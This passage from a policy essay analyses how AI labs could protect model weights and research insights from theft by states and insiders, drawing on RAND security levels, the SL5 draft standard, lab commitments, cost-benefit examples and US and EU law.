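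Even a correct guess leaves some risk, because RAND says only that SL4 will "likely" stop most OC4 operations. If a lab's defences stop 95% of attempts, a state that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Splitting up what people know

RAND's insight study draws on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the study's 20 experts attended, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. Six are new and specific to insights, including drawing an employee into talking about work and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

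The experts judged several of these methods feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about spying through people, which security software can't prevent. Those people include employees who say too much at a conference or among friends.

The study's central principle is compartmentalization, which means splitting knowledge so that no one person has all of it. Guarding a few important files is not enough, because insights can be very small.

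| Level | Examples of added protection | How the lab divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on important devices | No formal division |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Labelled documents, no personal devices, a programme to detect disloyal staff | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people |
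| ISL4 | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run outside the lab | Encryption between compartments, so that no single insider can collect a complete set |
| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |

Each security level for insights (ISL) builds on the matching level for weights (SL). A lab can still choose different levels for the two, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That would suit a lab that expects attackers to target its models but expects its methods to become known soon anyway.

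Compartments limit the damage a spy can do, but they don't make spies any less likely. Suppose that 200 people know all of a lab's important methods and that each has a 1% chance of working for a rival. The chance that at least one of them does is 87%, and that person can pass on everything. If the lab divides the same people and methods into ten equal compartments, the chance of a leak is still 87%, but each spy can reveal only a tenth of the methods. To make a leak less likely, the lab has to vet its staff better or tell fewer people.

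Compartmentalising information is awkward for AI research because many good ideas come from people who combine work from several areas. The experts also disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worthwhile, but most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists probably know more about what states can do, but they are also used to organisations whose staff accept such restrictions.

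### Two terabytes against one kilobyte

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares how much data a thief has to take to steal model weights or insights. A leading model's weights are about 2 terabytes. Dean counts a theft of insights as successful if it obtains about 1 kilobyte (roughly a paragraph of text) of the most important information from the past month. Dean puts the difference at a factor of about a million, but the two figures imply a factor of 2 billion.

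Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding a model is one of the best defences for weights, but it does little to protect insights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte file of weights takes more than seven months to leave, while an insight that fits in one kilobyte takes a hundredth of a second. Employees can also carry insights out in their memory, and Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American company had broad access to its insights.

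Research on compression by Brown and colleagues (January 2026) suggests that the size of model weights protects them less than their uncompressed size implies. A lab should therefore base its limit on outbound data on the smallest copy a thief could still use, and should not rely on that limit alone.

### A forecast from April 2025

Dean also forecast when the leading American and Chinese companies would reach each level. The forecast uses RAND's classes of attacker but its own definitions of the levels. For instance, a company reaches a given level for weights when it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months.

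| Target and period | Leading US company | Leading Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2025 | Level 2 | Little investment in security |
| Weights, 2026 | Level 3 | Level 3, with state help, after a mid-year merger of AI research |
| Weights, 2027 | Level 4 after China steals a model early in the year, then level 5 | Level 5 a few months before the US company |
| Insights, 2026 | Below level 3 | Level 2 |
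| Insights, 2027 and 2028 | Level 5 in 2028 | Level 4 by about mid-2027 |

The forecast for American weights in 2026 was about right. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises the same report as putting both below level 3.

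Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair reason to question the exact security level RAND assigned. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic described state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and sophisticated insiders, as outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could yet stop them.

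The half of the forecast about China has been less accurate. The predicted merger has not happened, and Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best open model, so nobody needs to steal them. But Chinese labs may guard their methods and the weights of their unreleased models.

Dean's most important prediction, that China will steal an American automated researcher in early 2027, cannot be tested yet. If China tried then, it would probably face defences built to stop criminals. Dean drew on polls at security workshops, where participants largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

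AI may also be making attackers stronger. On December 4, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using advanced AI tools to break into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). If the suspicion is right, even agencies with much more experience of foreign spies than any AI lab can fail to keep hackers out. RAND classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people an operation has. If AI agents can do some of those people's work, a group of ten may be able to attempt what used to take a hundred, and a security level that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be enough.

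### What SL5 would look like

RAND outlined SL5, and the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working out what a lab would have to build to meet it. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though neither they nor their companies necessarily endorse all of it. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a lab put it in place within six months of deciding to.

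The draft's main use case is a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. The lab would train its models and do its research on a network with no outside connections.

Inside that network, the lab would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility. Only code the lab had tested and approved could run in an enclave. The lab would run AI researchers' new experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in a confined environment, to keep untested code away from the weights.

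Hardware would cap the flow of data out of each enclave. A cap is harder to set for an automated researcher than for a stored file, because the researcher's work has to leave the enclave. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. A thousand copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce twice that. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having it send out only plans for experiments that less capable models outside would run.

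Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone, and two authorised people would have to approve critical operations on the weights. Staff would have one of five clearance levels, with more thorough vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. The buildings would have no wireless devices and would block electromagnetic signals that might reveal what the computers were doing.

Some of this technology is not ready. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into, and Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips did not fully meet this requirement. Chipmakers need years to add such features. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot,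 the lab would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

The cap on data does little to protect insights. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets to protect, but these would be spread across the isolated network, where many more people and programs could reach them. Automation could help, because if agents do most of the research, their records can stay on guarded servers and fewer people need to know the methods. Dean expected a leading lab to cut the number of people with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to about 100 during 2027.

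An isolated network cannot serve the public. RAND exempted models in commercial use from isolation, and said that protecting them to SL5 would take more research. A lab can therefore give its strongest protection to a model that only its own staff use. But if it also sells access to the same weights, a thief can go after the copies on the servers customers use.

### What the labs have committed to

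The leading developers have published policies that link security to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy matched RAND's scale most closely. It recommended roughly SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy used its own levels. The company promised strong safeguards before deploying models with "high" capability. It also said that if a model was capable of fully automated AI research, it would halt further development until it had worked out what security such a model needed.

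The other two policies from 2025 required less protection. In August, xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers who do not work for a state, which corresponds to SL3 at most. In February, Meta promised to restrict access to models that could enable catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and to protect them from theft. Its policy set no threshold for automated research, although a model could be very valuable to a rival's laboratory without being dangerous in any of those ways.

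Anthropic has changed its approach the most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that aimed to protect models from most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and its own employees, but from states only when they used broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states if AI research accelerated dramatically. The evaluation gave Anthropic 10% on whether it had set measurable targets for containing its models, because the policy offered only a vague estimate of how much to spend.

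Under those earlier versions, Anthropic had to meet fixed safeguards for each level of capability and had committed to pausing development if it could not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 change the policy's most significant update so far. The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own safety roadmap, and provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews. Outsiders may learn more from those reports than from a promise, as they did in August when Anthropic wrote that it could not stop the most capable states. But reporting this does not oblige Anthropic to wait until it can stop them.

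The newest commitment is a voluntary White House statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September 2026. It focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An independent audit could settle the disagreement between Anthropic and RAND if the auditors can inspect the systems that hold the weights.

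### Protection from the start of training

Many safety rules start to apply when a company releases a model. That timing makes sense for preventing misuse by customers, since there are none before release, but it makes little sense for preventing theft, because theft is the only way a rival can get an unreleased model.

RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, customer access over the internet, and copies that run on customers' own machines. An automated researcher might only ever be in the first three. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, would not have triggered a rule based on public release.

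Delaying a model's release does not protect its weights from theft. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive said the delay might be longer (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The extra time may prevent customers from misusing the model, but it also adds six weeks in which a rival cannot use the model without stealing it. A lab that delays a release for safety should protect the weights at least as well as it would protect a finished product.

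Waiting until training ends to protect the weights is too late. Labs save copies during training so that a crash does not destroy months of work, and a copy from the last few weeks may be nearly as good as the finished model. The lab therefore needs the right protection in place on the first day of training, based on what it expects the model to be able to do. It will sometimes guess too high and protect an ordinary model more than necessary, but if it guesses too low and someone steals a copy, it can't get that copy back.

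Insights need protection even earlier, because researchers usually test a new training method on small models before using it on a large one. By the time a lab starts to train an automated researcher, dozens of people may already know how it plans to do so.

Labs have little time to reach SL5. OpenAI would have to start a six-month training run in September 2027 to meet its March 2028 target for a full automated researcher. A lab that needed another six months to switch on SL5 would have to decide by March 2027, and would already need suitable buildings, chips and vetted staff. The SL5 Task Force hopes labs will have these in 2028 or 2029. Dean thought even a top-priority government effort would need about a year to get from SL3 to SL5, so a lab that started now would reach SL5 around the end of 2027.

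The first full automated researcher may therefore exist before any lab can protect it at SL5. A lab in that position could postpone training or accept a higher risk of theft. RAND advises organisations that need to reach several security levels quickly to start the slowest measures before they finish the easier ones. For SL5, the slowest measures include construction, chip design and staff vetting.

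### Matching levels to targets

The level of protection a target needs depends on how much a state would gain by stealing it. At the earlier invented figure of $100 million for each month of lag removed, and ignoring retaliation, stealing a product model that is 3 months ahead is worth $300 million. An OC4 operation costing $10 million is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3%, but an OC5 operation costing $1 billion would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

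Suppose instead that the state values an automated researcher at $5 billion, because it would speed up years of research and has military uses. A $1 billion operation is then worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of success. The true values are unknown, but if a state mounts an OC5 operation against any AI target, it will probably choose a model like this.

| Target | If a state would spend an OC4 budget | If a state would spend an OC5 budget |
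|---|---|---|
| Weights of a product model | SL4 | SL5, which nobody yet knows how to combine with serving customers |
| Weights of an internal automated researcher | SL4 from the first day of training | SL5 from the first day of training |
| Training methods and research records | ISL4 before large-scale training begins | ISL5 before large-scale training begins |

By this reasoning, the leading labs' protection is at least one level too low for the models they already sell, and would be at least two levels too low for an automated researcher that a major power badly wanted.

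Choosing a security level for insights is harder. ISL2 or ISL3 is enough for most methods, since competitors will probably discover them within a few months. The exceptions are the complete recipe for an automated researcher and the records of the research it does. At ISL4, a spy inside the lab should get only part of these. ISL5 may be out of reach for now, since Dean thought it almost impossible to achieve while as few as 200 people knew the latest methods.

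## Who should pay for stronger security, and its side effects

A lab that raised its defences from SL3 to SL5 would have to pay for buildings and guards and accept slower research, while others would get much of the benefit. Delaney and Acharya conclude that the market will produce too little security and that the US government should help. But government help has drawbacks, and some measures that protect secrets would also further restrict lawful ways of catching up.

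### Why a lab may protect too little

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what SL5 would cost. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 and perhaps a few of them to SL4, but no further.

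A hypothetical example shows why a lab might stop at SL3. Suppose the theft of its best model would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the country $8 billion, mostly by strengthening a rival's military. Moving to SL5 costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10%. The lab would avoid an expected loss of $600 million, less than the upgrade costs, so it stays at SL3. The country as a whole would avoid an expected loss of $3 billion for the same $1 billion. A government could change the lab's decision by paying a little over $400 million of the bill.

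A government could make the lab liable for the harm that a theft does to others. That would work poorly for espionage, because nobody can sue over a theft that is never discovered. A state that uses a stolen model in secret also takes no customers from the lab, so the lab's own loss may be small even when the national loss is very large.

One lab's spending on security also does less good if its competitors stay vulnerable. If three labs have equally good models, and each has a 40% chance of losing its model to a spy agency, the agency has a 78% chance of getting at least one. If one lab spends $1 billion to cut its own risk to 10%, the agency's chance falls only to 68%. If all three do so, it falls to 27%. A lab that moves first therefore bears the full cost and does fairly little for national security until the others follow.

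Delaney and Acharya give two more reasons. Labs depend on some of the same free software, such as open-source Python libraries, and each would prefer that somebody else find and fix the flaws. Security also takes so long to build that a company that waits for a breach or a scandal may start too late. A far-sighted company could start early without help, but doing so would slow it down. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the first company to get a very capable internal model gains a compounding advantage, which is a reason to accept more risk of theft to get there sooner.

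The case for leaving security to the labs is that they already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the money and engineers to do it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, but doubt that it holds against the most capable states. The argument seems largely right for weaker attackers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two lowest levels of protection for insights put little burden on a company, and the third, ISL3, is within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

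### What the experts disagreed about

The experts in the insight study argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture. Those who wanted strong security and those who worried about the expense agreed that the threat was real and that protection would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to the labs. They expect the trade-off to be harder for insights than for weights, because protecting what people know means restricting how they talk, travel and work.

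Whether strict security is worth it for a lab depends largely on the size of its lead. Suppose it slows the lab's research by 10%, or 1.2 months over a year, and cuts the chance of a theft that would wipe out its lead from 40% to 10%. A lab that is 4 months ahead saves 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months on average, which only offsets the delay. A lab that is 12 months ahead saves 3.6 months, three times the delay. Two experts could therefore agree about the effects of every security measure and still disagree about whether to adopt them, because they have different estimates of the lead.

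They may also have been counting different benefits. A security chief who has to justify a budget will think mainly about the company's losses, while a former intelligence officer may think about the country's. In the $1 billion example, SL5 is a bad purchase judged by the company's losses but a very good one judged by the country's.

### What a government could do

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States secures other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed people from government, AI companies and the security industry, and they describe four approaches for AI.

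| Approach | Why a lab would take part | Likely security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, backed by inspections | The government could fine it or suspend its operations | High, and aimed at stopping states | High |
| Security approval for companies that sell to the government | It wants federal contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | It wants a good reputation | Medium to low | Low |
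| Voluntary cooperation with government | It wants the help | Low | None |

Under mandatory standards, the labs would still pay. Spending on security would no longer put an American lab at a disadvantage to its American rivals, since they would all have to do it, but foreign labs would not. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and slow large ones, helping competitors in China.

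Some kinds of protection are hard for a company to get, however much it spends. Employment law limits what American companies can ask job applicants, and the companies have no access to intelligence files. A government could vet their staff, as the United States already does for some transport workers, and could test the labs' systems by attacking them. Ladish argues that intelligence agencies are the best judges of whether a lab has reached SL5, because they can do things commercial testers may not, such as placing a spy among the staff. For the highest level of insight protection, labs would need isolated buildings that meet strict government standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such buildings can take years to build and approve.

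Threat intelligence is cheaper to provide but less certain to help. People who spoke to Mitch and colleagues complained that the information the government gives companies is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies want to be the point of contact. Sending companies more of this information could bury the few useful warnings. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency, security clearances for some lab staff, and declassified summaries for everyone else. The summaries matter because an engineer with a clearance cannot repeat a classified warning to an uncleared colleague who has to fix the flaw.

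The US government also has a poor record of keeping its own secrets. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers took 22 million personnel records from it, including material from security clearance files. Applicants for a clearance have to list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a spy could use for blackmail. Vetting AI researchers would create similar files on them. Many of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, which can pay them more than the government.

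A bigger worry is that providing security could give a government too much control over AI. An agency that grants clearances decides who may work on the most advanced models, and an agency that guards the data centres can decide who enters them. Ladish favours a partnership between government and labs, possibly including partial nationalisation, but fears a government monopoly over such a powerful technology. The need for security makes a monopoly harder to avoid, because a few large projects are easier to defend than many and also easier for one government to control.

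This risk is much smaller if the government only provides services that labs can use without giving up any authority. For example, it could pay for research on AI chips that protect weights while running a model, since every lab would benefit and none has enough reason to pay for it alone. It could also write technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing security standards and found several that no standard covers, including software that constantly tries to extract the weights to test the defences.

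Customers may pay for some of the stronger security. Mahmood (2026) writes in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that many American institutions, especially government agencies, are slow to adopt AI agents because they worry about security. He

nce, Mahmood wants the government to promote strong standards for AI development. These customers mainly fear that someone will poison or hijack an agent they use. They have less reason to pay for protecting models the lab never sells, so the case for a public subsidy is strongest for internal models.

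### When security closes other channels

At ISL4 and above, a lab restricts its researchers' travel and reviews their social media posts, and it would presumably review their papers just as closely before publication. These measures make spying harder, but followers also learn less from papers, conferences and former employees. According to the substitution argument, this gives them more reason to steal.

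The net effect depends on which changes more. In the earlier break-even example, a follower 7 months behind could expect to make $80 million by stealing the leader's model, with a 40% chance of success. Suppose new security rules increase its lag to 9 months.

| Chance of success after the new rules | Expected profit from theft |
|---|---|
| 35% | $115 million |
| 31% | About $80 million, as before |
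| 20% | −$20 million |

Rules that inconvenience researchers but only slightly hinder spies make theft more attractive. In this example, the longer lag makes the theft about 29% more valuable, so the chance of success has to fall by more than 22% before the follower has less reason to steal than under the old rules.

Some measures avoid this problem. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave makes the file harder to steal without hindering competitors who read the lab's papers or hire its engineers. Compartments have a mixed effect because they limit both what a spy can learn and what an engineer can take to the next job. California voids most non-compete agreements, so compartments may be the most effective legal way for a lab there to stop its methods from leaving with its staff. A commercial lab might want them for that reason even if it did not fear spies.

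Publication review probably adds little to the incentive to steal, because the leading American labs already leave their most useful methods out of their papers. If they suddenly stopped publishing, that could still reveal something, as it did to Flyorov in 1942. Stopping staff from changing labs would add more to the incentive, because hiring is the lawful channel that exposes most of a lab's private work. But a follower that can no longer hire experienced people may also get less out of whatever it steals. The incentive would then rise less than it first appears, especially for stealing research records that are hard to use without help.

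Strict rules could also cause a lab to lose knowledge. Researchers who leave because they cannot travel, publish or talk to colleagues about their work take years of experience to competitors that may be less secure. Delaney and Acharya list harder recruitment among the drawbacks of security, since engineers are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. A lab that protects its weights first can put off the rules that researchers dislike most until it has a secret that justifies them.

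### Whether better security speeds up the race

Some people argue that stronger security would also make companies and governments try to build powerful AI faster. If a rival can steal the winner's model within weeks, coming first brings only a brief advantage and coming second does little harm. Secure weights would make the advantage last longer and losing more harmful, so everyone would try harder to win.

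This argument assumes that the competitors are close enough for extra effort to change the result, and that the risk of theft is holding them back now. The first assumption is plausible, since the best open-weight models are only three or four months behind the public frontier. The second is doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building more powerful models even though their defences would probably not stop a determined state. If the risk of theft has not slowed them down, removing it should not speed them up much. Removing it might do more to speed up a follower that had counted on stealing, because it would then have to spend more on its own research.

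The opposite argument is that theft speeds up the race, because a leader who knows that a rival has stolen its automated researcher can no longer be careful without risking its lead. Suppose the leader, working at full speed, could use this system to build a far more capable successor in 8 months. Its rival is 12 months behind and has fewer chips, so without theft it would need 12 months to build a similar researcher and another 16 to build the successor.

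| | Rival finishes after | Time the leader can spare |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 28 months | 20 months |
| Rival steals the researcher | 16 months | 8 months |
| Rival steals it and may work twice as fast as expected | Possibly 8 months | Possibly none |

The leader could use the spare time to test the successor, improve its safeguards or negotiate with the rival. After a theft, the leader has much less spare time, and if it is unsure how fast the rival can work, it may decide that it has none.

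This argument depends on a large lead. If the rival started only 3 months behind, it would finish after 19 months without the theft, so stealing the researcher would take 3 months of spare time from the leader instead of 12. The argument also assumes that the rival has enough chips to make good use of what it stole, and that the leader knows about or suspects the theft. A leader that suspected nothing would keep working at a careful pace and might find out too late that it had lost its lead.

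Spying can sometimes slow an AI race. Two governments that cannot see each other's progress may both assume the worst, whereas each might slow down if it knew that the other was not ahead. Counting a rival's missiles served a similar purpose in the Cold War, but it did not add to the spy's own arsenal, whereas stealing a copy of a model gives the thief all of its capabilities. Governments could instead let each other test their models under supervision, though neither could be sure that the other had shown its best one.

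When the stolen model is an automated researcher, the argument that theft speeds up the race is the stronger of the two, provided that the leader has a substantial lead to lose. If a lab tightens its security only after losing such a model, the thief already has a copy, and the lab will want to rebuild its lead quickly. Strong security before the model exists avoids that situation, and at present it seems unlikely to make labs race much harder than they already do.

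### What the law requires for internal models

California's *SB 53* (2025) is the clearest American law on protecting unreleased models. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

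The law sets no minimum level of security. A company that describes SL2 and provides SL2 complies, even if a state could easily steal the model. It may also leave out details that would help an attacker, which is sensible but makes the description harder to judge. The framework has to cover the security of weights, but not of training methods or research records.

New York came close to requiring companies to have cybersecurity protections, not just to describe their practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the state's RAISE bill for this in November 2025, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kwon and Casper describe its rules on internal use as nearly identical to California's. The amendment also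 cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services gained broad powers to make and enforce rules, so the department might still ask for more detail.

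| Law or proposal | Internal models | Reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes and follows its own security practices | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nearly the same, and large developers must register with the state | Within 72 hours if it counts as a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer manages serious risks throughout the model's life | Covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the model is never on sale |
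| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to models released outside the company | No separate rule for stolen weights |

The European rules go furthest on reporting. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the code, they should set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly SL3. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most models that a company uses internally in the EU, though nobody has tested this. But a developer has to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a general description of the company's procedures.

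Kwon and Casper find three gaps in both these rules and the Senate bill. First, the scope is unclear. California and New York require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines the word. Second, the timing suits finished products, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools between quarterly summaries. Third, regulators depend on what companies tell them, because an internal model has no customers who might notice a problem.

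A fourth gap is that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models seem to fall below the 10^26 threshold, even though some advanced the frontier when they came out. According to backslashN, Kaplan's figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run, which California's law also counts. Anthropic would still have duties for any model above the threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

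Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. That would fit an automated researcher much better than a threshold based on training, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of that use. They could more easily check a limit on how much computing power a company may use to run an internal model before complying with the rules. Such a limit would also restrict how long a poorly protected model could stay in use.

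Closer oversight creates its own security problem. Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Any copy it kept would be a second target for spies. Having inspectors examine the model inside the lab would avoid this, although they would need vetting too.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published export controls that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have influenced where American companies stored their weights abroad, but it would have done little to protect a model in an American data centre. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws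 that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

None of these laws changes the lab's decision in the $1 billion example. If a developer breaks its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, which is 0.1% of what SL5 would cost in that example. A developer can also avoid the fine by promising less in its framework.
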